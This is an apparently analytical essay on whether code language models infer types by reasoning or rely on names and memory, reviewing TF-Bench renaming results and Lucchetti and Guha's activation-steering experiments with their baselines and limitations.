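He and colleagues tested 64 models, running each three times and averaging the results. They summarise the effect of rewriting as a robustness score, which is accuracy without names divided by accuracy with names:

$$RS(m) = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{pure}}(m)}{\text{Acc}(m)}.$$

The table gives results for some of the better-known models. He and colleagues added the last three after submitting the paper, and the robustness scores for those three follow from the formula.

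| Model | With names | Without names | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4% | 55.9% | 62% |
| o3 | 81.9% | 52.7% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 51.6% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 38.1% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.9% | 33.5% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 53.0% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 62% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.6% | 41.1% | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score without names, 55.85% (105 of the 188 tasks). A program that applied the rules of type inference would score the same after the names changed, but the fifteen models in the main comparison lost between 29 and 47 percentage points.

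Claude 3.7 Sonnet still gave the correct type for more than half of the functions when no name could help. It is very unlikely to guess a full signature by chance, so it does not depend on names alone. It may have worked these types out by analysing the functions, or it may have used patterns like the one in the `break` task.

Accuracy with names predicts accuracy without them poorly. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano score less than one point apart with names and almost eleven points apart without. He and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its small models to imitate the large one, and that models learn superficial knowledge better than reasoning this way. OpenAI has not published the details, so this is a guess. Whatever the cause, the gap matters to anyone who chooses a model by its score on ordinary code.

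Accuracy without names is more useful than the robustness score, which divides it by accuracy with names and so can be high just because a model does poorly with names. o3 has the highest robustness score because its accuracy with names was especially low, though it was less accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with names and without. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite-Code model solves only 20.7% of the tasks with names and 10.6% without, but its robustness score of 51% is better than GPT-4o's.

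He and colleagues also tested each operator separately on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Rewriting type names reduced accuracy most, followed by rewriting function and variable names, while rewriting type variables had little effect. Type names therefore mattered more here than variable names, the cue most studied in work on Python.

Memorisation could explain this pattern fairly well. The Prelude is older than all of these models, and its code is very probably in their training data. A model that recognises `break` can reproduce its memorised type. That answer becomes wrong when `Bool` is renamed to `T1`, but stays right when only `a` is renamed to `t1`, because the scoring ignores how type variables are named. Renaming `break` makes the function harder to recognise. The same pattern could also arise if models do derive types but make more mistakes with unfamiliar names.

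### Letting the model reason first

The prompt in TF-Bench tells models to output the type and nothing else. Some models nevertheless generate a stretch of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and He and colleagues could switch this on and off in three of them:

| Model | With names, reasoning off → on | Without names, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% → 90.4% | 46.8% → 55.9% |
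| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2% → 83.5% | 30.3% → 51.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.5% → 86.7% | 35.6% → 44.2% |

He and colleagues divide the gain from reasoning when names are removed by the gain when names are kept, and call the result reasoning effectiveness. It is 3.41 for Claude, 3.90 for Gemini and 1.37 for Qwen3. Since all three values are above 1, they conclude that reasoning improves real analysis of the program more than it improves the use of names.

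That conclusion seems too strong for two of the three models. Claude already solved 87.8% of the tasks with names, which left little room for a gain. If we instead measure the share of remaining errors that reasoning removed, it helped Claude more with names (22%) than without (17%), and the same was true of Qwen3 (32% and 13%). Only Gemini shows the expected pattern, with 24% of errors removed with names and 30% without. Reasoning clearly helps on tasks without names, but the evidence that it helps more on those tasks is weak.

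### Training on code and training on mathematics

He and colleagues compared models before and after extra training on code and found mixed results. The large version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gained 42.6 points with names and 25.5 without. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gained 8.0 points with names but lost 4.3 without. All three models with extra training on mathematics improved more without names than with them. For example, Mathstral gained 2.1 points with names and 7.4 without. He and colleagues conclude that code-tuned models tend to rely on names, while maths-tuned models are more likely to reason.

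The maths-tuned models gain consistently, but there are only three of them, and the case against code training is weaker than it looks. If code training made models depend more on names, their robustness scores should fall. He and colleagues' formula, applied to their own figures, shows the score rising in five of the seven code-tuned models. For the large DeepSeek-Coder-V2, it rises from 29% to 45%. It falls only for Codestral and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Codestral's score falls to 18% from either 32% or 24%, depending on whether its base model's accuracy without names is 19.68% or 14.89%. He and colleagues report both figures, in different tables.

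The comparison is also not quite equal because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, the Qwen models tuned on mathematics start from Qwen2 and those tuned on code start from the newer Qwen2.5. A cautious reading is that maths training reduced the dependence on names in every case they tried, and code training did so in only some. This matters for type prediction in Python because Lucchetti and Guha study code models, some of them small.

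### Where scores stand now

The best result without names, 55.85%, came from a model released in February 2025. The newer models that He and colleagues added, GPT-5 and two from the Claude 4 generation, did not beat it, although the Claude results may be too low because of a performance problem at Anthropic at the time. The documentation for *TF-Bench* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to run other models but includes no leaderboard. The best score therefore predates current models and does not establish their limit.

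More recent studies of type prediction include newer models but don't necessarily test renaming. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) evaluates SALT, a tool that uses static analysis to guide a language model, on twelve Python projects with 12,984 places for a type annotation, and GPT-5.5 is among the models it uses. Its research questions cover how accurate SALT is, how much it uses the language model, what each component contributes, and where it typically succeeds and fails. Such results can help a developer choose a tool, but they don't show whether the model would give the same answers if the variables had other names.

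The closest result to a 2026 finding on renaming is in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. In its test, the model chooses one of 15 type labels for a variable whose type is determined by the nearby code, with annotations, comments and other direct hints removed. The conditions compared include neutral names ("anonymous" in the paper) and misleading names ("confusing").

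GPT-4o mini was 5.4 points more accurate with confusing names than with anonymous ones (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 9.8). This was the only statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons, and it is the opposite of what we should see if models mainly followed names, since confusing names should then lower accuracy the most.

On TF-Bench, the same GPT-4o mini's accuracy falls from 82.1% with names to 25.9% without them. The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. Choosing a label such as "string" for a variable that the code sets to a piece of text takes one short step. TF-Bench asks for the complete type of a function, which can take several steps, and it also disguises the names of the types. So a model may not need names when the type takes one short step to work out, but may rely on names or memory when it takes several. This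 would fit both results, but testing it directly would require varying the number of steps and the names separately within one set of programs.

### Why the same score can have several explanations

Suppose two models each solve 56% of the tasks without names. One has learned to derive types, but unfamiliar names often keep it from doing so. The other only copies the type of the outermost function, which happens to be right 56% of the time. Their scores are identical, but only the first model has a dormant ability that could be recovered.

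Looking at which tasks each model solves could help show whether it only copies types from the prompt, because a copying model should fail whenever the right type does not appear there. But this check only rules out the shortcut that the tester thought of, and a large model may have learned many others.

The kind of mistake a model makes also provides some information. He et al. sort wrong answers into eight categories, including types that are too general, arguments in the wrong order, and failures to follow the instructions. A model that gets every part of a type right but swaps two arguments has evidently done some of the type inference, but accuracy counts its answer the same as no answer.

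A model can give a wrong answer because it didn't use an ability it has. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason first, it solved a net 39 more tasks with the names removed, so its earlier failures on those tasks can't have come from a complete lack of the necessary skill. But it reasons by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, so this gain doesn't establish that it can derive types internally. A code model that fills in a single annotation can't write out such steps and must have the answer ready by the last token of the prompt.

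Right answers are also ambiguous because the model may remember them. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tests for this on the related task of predicting what a program outputs. It gives models familiar benchmark programs with new inputs that change the correct output, and counts how often they still give the old one. Models sometimes did so when the original names were in place, but such answers dropped sharply, often to zero, when the names were disguised. This suggests that the names had been triggering recall of memorised results.

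A similar test would work for types. One could take an annotated file, keep every name it defines, and change how a function uses an argument so that the argument's type changes. In `label(n)`, for example, `n.upper() + ":"` might become `str(n + 1) + ":"`, which requires `n` to be a number. A model that still predicted `str` would be repeating a memorised answer or following some cue that survived the change. A model that switched to `int` would have passed a harder test than renaming, but it might have switched only because the word `upper` was gone.

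Enough tests of this kind could considerably narrow the possible explanations for right answers. Wrong answers are harder to interpret from the output alone, because the model may still have computed the right type somewhere in its layers.

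## Correcting wrong types by steering activations

Lucchetti and Guha tested whether a model that writes a wrong type can still produce the right one. They used activation steering, adding the same vector to the model's activations on many failing prompts without changing its weights. The right types differ across these prompts, and the vector can't contain them all, so if the model now gets them right, it must be taking them from the prompts.

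Earlier researchers used steering to reduce dishonesty and flattery in chat models. One such method, Inference-Time Intervention by Li and colleagues, raised the language model Alpaca's score on a truthfulness test from 32.5% to 65.1%, according to *Steering*, a Northeastern University course note by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024). The method was based on the idea that a model may represent what is true even when it writes something false. Lucchetti and Guha make much the same argument about types.

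### Building the vector

The vector comes from pairs of an original prompt $p^+$ and a failing prompt $p^-$ with the same right type $t$. Lucchetti and Guha run the model on each prompt and record the activation at every layer for the last token before the answer. If $A_\ell(p)$ is that activation at layer $\ell$, the steering vector for the layer is the mean difference over a set $D$ of pairs:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+_i,\,p^-_i,\,t_i)\in D}\big(A_\ell(p^+_i) - A_\ell(p^-_i)\big).$$

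They use hundreds of pairs for each selection of edits. To steer a new failing prompt, they run the model up to layer $\ell$, add $v_\ell$ to the last token's activation, and run the remaining layers as usual.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take two pairs:

| Pair | $A(p^+)$ | $A(p^-)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
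| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |

The mean of the two differences is $v = (2, 1)$. Suppose the model gives the right type whenever the first coordinate is above 1.25, which fits all four prompts in the table. A new failing prompt has its activation at (−0.5, 0). Adding $v$ moves it to (1.5, 1), which is past the threshold, so the model's answer becomes right. If the activation starts at (−1.5, 0), adding $v$ only moves it to (0.5, 1), and the answer stays wrong.

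The second coordinate also goes up by 1, although it has no effect on the answer. The mean includes every systematic difference between original and edited prompts, even those that don't matter for types. For example, edited programs contain odd names such as `__tmp0`, so part of a real steering vector may reflect how ordinary the code looks.

There is a good reason to use a difference of means and not something more elaborate. Loftus and colleagues describe a result by Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues which shows that it is the smallest change that makes the averages of two groups match. To see why, let $H$ be the activation of a random failing prompt, let $\mu^-$ and $\mu^+$ be the average activations of failing and original prompts, and let $s$ be any function that moves the failing prompts so that their average becomes $\mu^+$. Then

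$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(H) - H\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert \mathbb{E}[s(H) - H]\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert \mu^+ - \mu^-\rVert^2,$$

because the average of a squared length is at least the squared length of the average. Adding $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ to every failing prompt changes each one by exactly this amount, so no other function can do the job with a smaller average change.

This guarantee covers only the averages. In the example, steering moves the two failing prompts in the table to (2, 2) and (3, 1). Their average is then (2.5, 1.5), the same as for the original prompts, but neither matches its own original. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular prompt ends up with the right answer.

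### Why one vector can't contain the answers

The difference for pair $i$ has a part $c$ that all the pairs share and a part $e_i$ that is specific to the program:

$$A_\ell(p^+_i) - A_\ell(p^-_i) = c + e_i.$$

The specific part includes whatever distinguishes `float` from the model's wrong answer in one program, and `Config` from its wrong answer in another. If the specific parts point in many different directions, they largely cancel in the average, so $v_\ell$ is close to $c$.

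Lucchetti and Guha's test sets make it hard to succeed by favouring one type. No type is the right answer to more than four of the 100 prompts, so a vector that only pushed the model towards `str` could correct at most four. To correct 50, the model must predict at least 13 different types. In the 2024 version, which allowed up to 25 prompts per type, they also compared accuracy on common and rare types, and found that the vectors didn't favour the common ones.

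So the model must get the particular type from the prompt, but not necessarily by analysing how the program uses the variable. On prompts where the model only narrowly fails, a vector might restore the right answer just by making the wrong one less likely. The right type could also come from a surface cue that survived the edits, such as the function's name.

### Five models and seventy test sets

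The 2025 version covers five models with one to seven billion parameters: StarCoderBase 1B and 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. They include models trained only on code and general-purpose models. The two Instruct models were further trained to follow instructions.

For each model, Lucchetti and Guha built a separate test set for every pairing of a language, Python or TypeScript, with one of seven combinations of edits. The edits were renaming variables, renaming types and deleting annotations, applied alone, in pairs or all together. Across all models, this gives 70 test sets of 100 prompts each. Each model gets every prompt in its test sets wrong before steering, so steering accuracy starts at zero.

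A hundred prompts are enough to detect a large effect but not to rank the models. If steering corrects 55 of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so models at 50% and 60% may not really differ. The test sets also contain only failures, so they don't show how many correct predictions the same vector would make wrong if it were applied to every prompt.

Lucchetti and Guha built the steering vectors from one set of programs and tested them on prompts made from another. They also measured accuracy on the original programs, to check whether the vectors work only there. The 2024 version compares accuracy on the two sets in 28 cases, covering two models, two languages and seven selections of edits. Accuracy was lower on the new programs in only five cases, and the largest drop was from 42% to 36%. The 2025 version also reports about equal accuracy on the two sets. A vector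 therefore also works on new programs of the same kind, with the same kinds of edits.

### Which layers respond

Lucchetti and Guha steered one, three or five adjacent layers at a time, trying different starting layers from the bottom of the model to the top. In the 2025 TypeScript results, steering worked best in the later middle layers of every model. In the 2024 version, they settled on layers close to the middle, using layers 10–14 of 24 for StarCoderBase-1B and layers 19–23 of 42 for StarCoderBase-7B.

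Early layers don't respond to steering because the steering vector captures very little difference between the original and edited prompts there. Both prompts end with the same fill-in-the-middle marker, and in early layers that token's activation mostly represents the marker itself, as the 2024 version points out. The difference grows as later layers bring in information from the rest of the program.

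Steering in the last few layers probably fails for another reason. By then the model's next word is nearly determined, and the difference between the two activations mostly reflects the two particular types involved. These differences vary from program to program and cancel in the average. Even if they didn't, few layers would remain for looking up the right type. In the middle layers, a steering vector that is not specific to one type can still affect how the model uses the rest of the prompt. This explanation fits the results, but Lucchetti and Guha didn't test it separately.

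Steering five layers worked better than steering one. Lucchetti and Guha take this as a sign that the mechanism for predicting types may span several layers. The 2024 version adds that the number of layers mattered little for renamed types, where steering already worked well, but mattered considerably for harder cases such as deleted annotations.

Steering at five layers is also a stronger push, though, and this could explain the improvement without any mechanism that spans layers. A change to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. If $h$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $f$ the computation of the next layer, steering at both gives

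$$h + v_\ell + f(h + v_\ell) + v_{\ell+1}.$$

The vector $v_\ell$ is still in the activation when $v_{\ell+1}$ is added. The two vectors also overlap, since $v_{\ell+1}$ is $v_\ell$ plus the average difference that one more layer makes. Five additions may therefore push the activation several times as far as one. In the two-dimensional example, the prompt at (−1.5, 0) stayed wrong after one addition of (2, 1), but a second addition moves its first coordinate to 2.5, well past the threshold.

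If the prompts with harder edits start further from the right answer, stronger steering would also explain why extra layers helped them most. Adding one vector at a single layer, multiplied by two, three or five, would show how much of the gain comes from strength alone. If steering at five layers still did better than the best multiplied vector at one layer, that would be decent evidence that the computation is spread over several layers.

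### How many failures steering corrects

In the 2025 version, steering five layers corrected 50% to 60% of the failing TypeScript prompts with all the edits combined, depending on the model. It did best when the only edits were renamed types, correcting up to 80% of those prompts. Lucchetti and Guha report similar results for Python, with higher accuracy for certain edits.

These figures are the highest test accuracies across all starting layers, so they are probably a little too high. If several neighbouring starting layers work about equally well, the one that scores best on 100 prompts does so partly by luck. Luck could account for a few percentage points, but not for an effect of 50 points.

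The 2024 version gives exact figures for the two StarCoderBase models. Its test sets are larger, with between 297 and 1,773 prompts each. All the numbers in this table come from that version:

| Edits used to make the model fail | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rename types | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
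| Delete annotations | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Rename types and variables | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Rename types, delete annotations | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Rename variables, delete annotations | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| All edits | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

For StarCoderBase-1B in Python, the vector corrected 90% of the failures caused by renamed types (about 436 of 484 prompts) but only 24% of those caused by renamed variables (about 186 of 773). The gap is similar in the other three columns. A random vector corrected 17% of the 1B model's renamed-variable failures in Python, so the computed vector added only seven percentage points.

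The figure for all edits together does not show this gap. In all twelve cases in the table where Lucchetti and Guha combined two kinds of edit, the accuracy was between the accuracies for the two kinds alone. We should expect this if each combined set is a mixture, in which some prompts fail because of a renamed type and others because of a renamed variable. The 50% to 60% in the 2025 version is probably also an average over different kinds of edit, and would change if the edits occurred in other proportions.

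### Why renamed variables are harder to correct

Lucchetti and Guha don't offer a specific explanation for the low accuracy on renamed variables, but the split into a shared part $c$ and a specific part $e_i$ suggests one. The failures may have more in common when types are renamed than when variables are. For example, after types are renamed, the model might keep predicting familiar type names that no longer fit the file, and a single steering vector that counters this would correct many programs.

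Renaming a variable removes different evidence in each program. The name `config` suggests a dictionary, `count` an integer and `path` a string. Because this evidence is mostly specific to each program, it cancels in the average, and no single vector can restore it. The model has to find the type some other way, and it failed to do so on about three quarters of these prompts.

Renamed variables were the hardest failures to correct, which matters because variable names are the surface cue at the centre of the debate. If steering switched on a dormant ability to derive types from use, these failures should be among the easier ones to correct, since renaming a variable doesn't change how it is used. The latent-computation hypothesis can be defended in two ways. The code in many of these programs may not determine the type, in which case analysis couldn't recover it, or the steering vector may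 be too crude to switch the ability on. Neither explanation is implausible, but the high accuracy on renamed types doesn't show whether the model can derive types from use when variables are renamed.

Steering doesn't seem to work better on larger models. StarCoderBase-7B had lower steering accuracy than the 1B model in most comparisons, although the two models fail on different prompts, and the larger model's may be harder.

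### Wrong answers that pass the type checker

Some of the failures that remain after steering may not be real mistakes, since an answer that differs from the programmer's annotation can still pass the type checker. Lucchetti and Guha filled in the failing prompts with the model's wrong answers and ran the type checker on them. Across the 70 test sets, the share of these programs that passed had a strong negative correlation with steering accuracy ($r = -0.687$), meaning that steering tended to correct fewer answers in test sets where more of the wrong answers passed the type checker.

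Lucchetti and Guha found that most of these acceptable but unexpected answers were types less precise than the programmer's, such as `any`, or `dict` in place of `Config`. They conclude that steering corrects predictions that cause type errors but doesn't make vague types more precise. Steering should be good at correcting errors such as an invented `Repository` type.

The correlation is only indirect evidence for this conclusion. The share of acceptable answers accounts for about 47% of the variation in steering accuracy between test sets ($r^2$), but all prompts in a test set have the same kind of edit, which could be responsible for both. If renamed types tend to produce type errors and are also easy to correct for some other reason, the correlation would appear even if steering corrected errors and vague answers equally often within each set. A better check would compare the two kinds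 of wrong answer within the same test set.

If the conclusion is right, it could have two causes. First, the activations may have no shared direction that leads from vague types to precise ones. The steering pairs come from the same kinds of edits as the test prompts, so they presumably include vague answers too, but steering with their average wasn't enough to correct such answers. Second, an edit may have deleted the evidence for a precise type, in which case no vector should be able to restore that type reliably.

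A vague answer counts against the model only if the code determines a more precise one. For example, the model might answer `dict` although the code reads an attribute that only `Config` has. One could separate the two causes by keeping only programs whose code determines the precise type, then building a steering vector from the pairs where the model's wrong answer was merely vague. Lucchetti and Guha leave finding a way to control precision to future work.

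Steering accuracy also doesn't count some partial successes. If steering turns the made-up type `Repository` into `Any`, a program that failed the type checker now passes, but steering accuracy doesn't change. The same is true if the model answers with an alias that the tool added, such as `Type1` for `float`. The share of steered programs that pass the checker could therefore be higher than the steering accuracy, and it is the more relevant number for someone who only wants the code to type-check.

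### From a technique to a claim about what models learn

In the 2025 paper, Lucchetti and Guha argue for the latent-computation hypothesis over the surface-cue hypothesis. They conclude that these models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, that it often fails to activate on the edited programs, and that steering can activate it.

They support this with the accuracy of steering on new programs and with the finding that vectors from Python also work on TypeScript and vice versa. They add that the mechanism is hard to activate by prompting, since putting two example tasks in the prompt nearly always corrected fewer answers than steering did. They conclude more broadly that outputs alone aren't enough to judge what a model has learned.

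In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha already suggested that such a mechanism exists, but much of the paper presents steering as a way to make models more robust. They found steering about as accurate as fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task. They also proposed that a coding assistant could switch a steering vector on when it needs to add types and off afterwards. They left studying the underlying causal mechanism to future work.

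The 2025 version largely dropped the practical proposal and made the mechanism its main claim. It tested five models instead of two and added the comparison with prompting and the analysis of wrong answers that type-check. Both versions use the same central experiment, which adds a mean difference in activations to the last token and counts how many answers become right. This directly measures whether steering improves accuracy, so it supports the 2024 proposal quite well. The 2025 claim also requires an inference from the fact that the vector helps to why it helps.

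A change in the output after steering doesn't by itself show that the model has gone back to analysing the code. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) later used the same kind of vector, a difference of means, to change which programming language or library a code model uses. The vectors made three open-weight models use the target much more often when the prompt stated no preference, and they often had an influence even when the prompt included an instruction to do the opposite. Such vectors can evidently impose an outcome that contradicts the prompt. Imposing the right type this way is harder, since the right type differs from program to program.

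Lucchetti and Guha also limit their claim to languages that are common in training data. They note that it may not hold for Typed Racket or Luau, two less common gradually typed languages, because models predict types in them very poorly.

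## Whether successful steering proves a type-prediction mechanism

The best argument for Lucchetti and Guha's claim starts from the fact that the steering vector is the same for every prompt. Let $A_\ell(p)$ be the last token's activation at the steered layer, $C(p)$ the activations of the earlier tokens, which later layers can still read, and $g$ everything the model does from that layer on. The steered answer is then

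$$\hat{t}(p) = g\big(A_\ell(p) + v_\ell,\; C(p)\big).$$

If the steered model correctly answers `float` for one program and `Config` for another, the difference must come from $A_\ell(p)$ or $C(p)$, which the model computed from the programs. So on many failing prompts, the model had enough information to identify the right type even though it predicted a wrong one.

This seems right, but the type could still come from a name left in the code or from memory of the original file, and almost any intervention might change a wrong answer that the model only slightly favoured. Most of Lucchetti and Guha's comparisons test why the vector helps rather than where the type comes from.

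### Random vectors

Since the search for failing prompts favours borderline cases, the right type is often a close second, and any disturbance to the activations might put it first. Lucchetti and Guha describe this possibility as steering that merely adds noise, which would amount to drawing another sample from the model's output. To test it, they replaced the steering vector with a random one. This table gives the percentage of failing prompts that each vector corrected in the 2024 version, with the computed vector first and the random vector second:

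| Edits used to make the model fail | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24 / 17 | 29 / 26 | 20 / 11 | 26 / 9 |
| Rename types | 90 / 10 | 75 / 11 | 84 / 7 | 69 / 7 |
| Delete annotations | 48 / 20 | 41 / 31 | 49 / 11 | 39 / 18 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 / 13 | 49 / 9 | 56 / 10 | 36 / 5 |
| Rename types, delete annotations | 60 / 11 | 63 / 11 | 59 / 9 | 67 / 5 |
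| Rename variables, delete annotations | 39 / 18 | 30 / 22 | 41 / 10 | 27 / 8 |
| All edits | 36 / 16 | 51 / 11 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 4 |

The computed vector did better in all 28 comparisons, and for renamed types the difference is enormous. Noise can't explain that.

Renaming variables is the most direct test of whether a model depends on names, and steering was much less effective there. For StarCoderBase-1B, the computed vector beat the random one by seven points in Python and three in TypeScript. If we treat the two TypeScript results as independent samples of 539 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference runs from about −2 to 8, so there may be no difference. The 7B model's margins were nine points in Python and seventeen in TypeScript, which are too large to be sampling error. The evidence that the computed vector works better than a random one on renamed variables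 therefore comes mainly from the larger model, and even there about three quarters or more of the failures remained.

These calculations don't account for how much results vary between random vectors. Lucchetti and Guha describe steering with a single random vector, and an average over about twenty would be a more reliable baseline.

The random vector also shows roughly how easily the model's wrong answers could be changed. With StarCoderBase-1B, the random vector corrected 17% to 31% of the failures when the only edit was renaming variables or deleting annotations, but only 10% or 11% when the only edit was renaming types. In many of the first group's failures, the model probably rated the correct type almost as likely as the wrong one. The wrong answers after types were renamed seem to have been harder to change, which makes it more striking that the computed vector corrected so many of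 them.

The random vector's results complicate the opening argument. On TypeScript programs with renamed variables, it corrected 26% of 539 prompts, or about 140. No type was the right answer to more than 25 prompts in this set, so one random vector produced at least six different right types. A fixed vector can evidently correct several types without affecting anything specific to types, as long as the model already assigns the right type almost as much probability as the wrong one it predicts.

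### The length of the random vector

A random vector is a fair baseline only if adding it changes the model's activations by about as much as adding the computed one. Lucchetti and Guha call theirs "randomly initialized" in the 2024 version and random in the 2025 version. Neither description gives the vector's length, and in November 2024 Loftus and colleagues listed the code as still to be released, so it is unclear whether the two vectors were equally long.

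If each coordinate of the random vector comes from a standard normal distribution, the vector's length in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 45 for $d = 2{,}000$. Adding it then shifts the model's activations more than four times as far as adding a computed vector of length 10, but less than a quarter as far as adding one of length 200.

Either mismatch would make the random vector look worse than it should. A vector that is too short changes few answers, and one that is too long stops the model from answering sensibly. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical analysis of steering with differences of means, excessive strength concentrates the model's probability on a few tokens or makes its output effectively independent of the prompt. Some of the 7B model's results would fit this. On TypeScript with all edits, the random vector corrected 4% of 630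 prompts, and a model that always wrote the same type could get up to 25 of them right, which is also 4%.

Multiplying the random vector $r$ by $\lVert v_\ell \rVert / \lVert r \rVert$ gives it the same length as $v_\ell$. Even then, a random direction is a weak baseline, because in 2,000 dimensions only about 2% of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction, including whichever one separates the right type from the wrong one.

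A harder baseline would use real activations. One could take the same pairs of prompts, reverse the sign of the activation difference in a random half of them, and average as before. The part that all the pairs share would cancel, and the remainder, scaled to the length of the steering vector, would reflect ordinary variation between programs. If the computed vector still outperformed this baseline by a wide margin, that would be much better evidence that the shared part produces the steering effect.

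### Backup circuits

In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha raise a related worry from work by McGrath and colleagues on self-repair in language models. A backup circuit is a set of components that takes over when something disturbs the ones that normally do a job. If steering only disturbs the model and a backup circuit then supplies the type, the vector isn't improving the model's usual way of predicting types.

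They again reply by comparing the computed vectors with random ones. If any disturbance could trigger the backup, random vectors should work nearly as well as computed ones, and they don't. This answers the objection about disturbances in general, but not about more selective ones. Suppose one group of components predicts types from names, and another, which usually has little influence, predicts them from usage. A vector that happened to weaken the first group would let the second determine the prediction, and a random vector would rarely affect the right components.

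This would partly support Lucchetti and Guha, since the model would contain a mechanism that derives types from use. But the model might rely on that mechanism only when steered, and still get its right answers on the original programs from names. The experiment corrects failures, so it can't by itself show how the model ordinarily gets answers right. One could test this by checking whether the components that matter on steered prompts also matter on original prompts.

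### New programs that the model may remember

Steering is about as accurate on new programs as on the programs used to build the steering vectors, and Lucchetti and Guha removed any overlap in source programs between the two sets. This fairly convincingly rules out the possibility that a vector works only because it stores something about the programs used to build it.

Although the steering vector was not built from these programs, most of the models were trained on the original files. Lucchetti and Guha assume that the edited versions are unlike anything in the training data, which is doubtful for small edits. A 70-line file with one renamed argument is still largely the same as the original. A model may memorize `config: dict` from the original, fail to retrieve it once `config` is renamed to `__tmp0`, and retrieve it again under steering.

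The original prompt in each pair is often text the model has seen word for word, and the failing prompt is an altered copy. The mean difference could therefore include whatever distinguishes remembered text from slightly unfamiliar text.

The opening argument is as consistent with recall as with analysis, because a remembered type also varies from program to program and comes from the model rather than the vector. Applying the same edits to files written after the model's training data was collected would help separate the two. If steering corrected as many failures on those files, memory of them couldn't be the reason.

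### Two worked examples in the prompt

Lucchetti and Guha proposed in 2024 that the model might also fail because it doesn't recognise the task as type prediction. They linked steering to earlier research on task vectors, which are internal representations of the task that a prompt describes.

In 2025, Lucchetti and Guha put two edited programs with their correct types into the prompt and found that this had a negligible effect. If the model only needed the task specified, the examples should have helped, since examples are the usual way to specify a task for a language model.

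They take this to mean that the mechanism is hard to activate by prompting. The result is at least as plausibly evidence against their 2024 explanation, because the model still fails when the examples identify the task. On that reading, the vector must supply something other than a reminder of the task.

The comparison also favours steering. Each vector comes from hundreds of pairs, and Lucchetti and Guha plot the best steering results, while the prompt contains just two examples. Two extra programs may also distract a model with only a billion parameters. Twenty short examples would be a stronger baseline. For the models trained to follow instructions, a plain request to ignore names and look at how the code uses the argument would also be stronger.

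Prompting and steering may also give different results for a more basic reason. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt could produce. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the activations that prompts produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves an activation off its point, and it is very unlikely to land exactly on another.

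To make this precise, let $F(s; \Theta)$ be the activation on prompt $s$ of a model with weights $\Theta$. In simplified notation, the squared distance between the steered activation for $s$ and the natural activation for another prompt $s'$ is

$$q(\Theta, v) = \big\lVert F(s'; \Theta) - \big(F(s; \Theta) + v\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

For common kinds of language model, $q$ is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and is not zero everywhere. It is therefore zero only on a set with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to difference-of-means vectors, provided that each side of the difference averages at least two prompts. One pair isn't enough because adding $A(p^+) - A(p^-)$ to $A(p^-)$ gives exactly $A(p^+)$, which a real prompt produces.

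Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence about what prompts can make a model do. The warning supports Lucchetti and Guha on one point, since the failure of two examples doesn't show that steering found nothing. It also weakens their case, because steering puts the model into a state that no program would produce, and the model may then do something it never does without steering.

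How much this matters depends on how far steered activations are from natural ones, which the theorem doesn't address. If a steered activation is very close to a natural one, the model probably behaves the same way. Mishra and colleagues found clear gaps in their experiments, but they add the vector at every token, which is a larger intervention than adding it only at the last token. For type prediction, one could measure whether steered activations are about as close to the original prompts' activations as those are to each other.

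### Python vectors on TypeScript programs

A vector built from Python might depend on details of Python text. To test this, Lucchetti and Guha took vectors from one language and used them on failing prompts in the other. The figures for StarCoderBase-1B, from the 2024 version, are again percentages of failing prompts corrected:

| Edits | Python prompts, TypeScript vector | Python prompts, Python vector | TypeScript prompts, Python vector | TypeScript prompts, TypeScript vector |
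|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 20 | 29 |
| Rename types | 85 | 90 | 77 | 75 |
| Delete annotations | 38 | 48 | 36 | 41 |
| Rename types and variables | 38 | 56 | 55 | 49 |
| Rename types, delete annotations | 60 | 60 | 64 | 63 |
| Rename variables, delete annotations | 26 | 39 | 36 | 30 |
| All edits | 27 | 36 | 34 | 51 |

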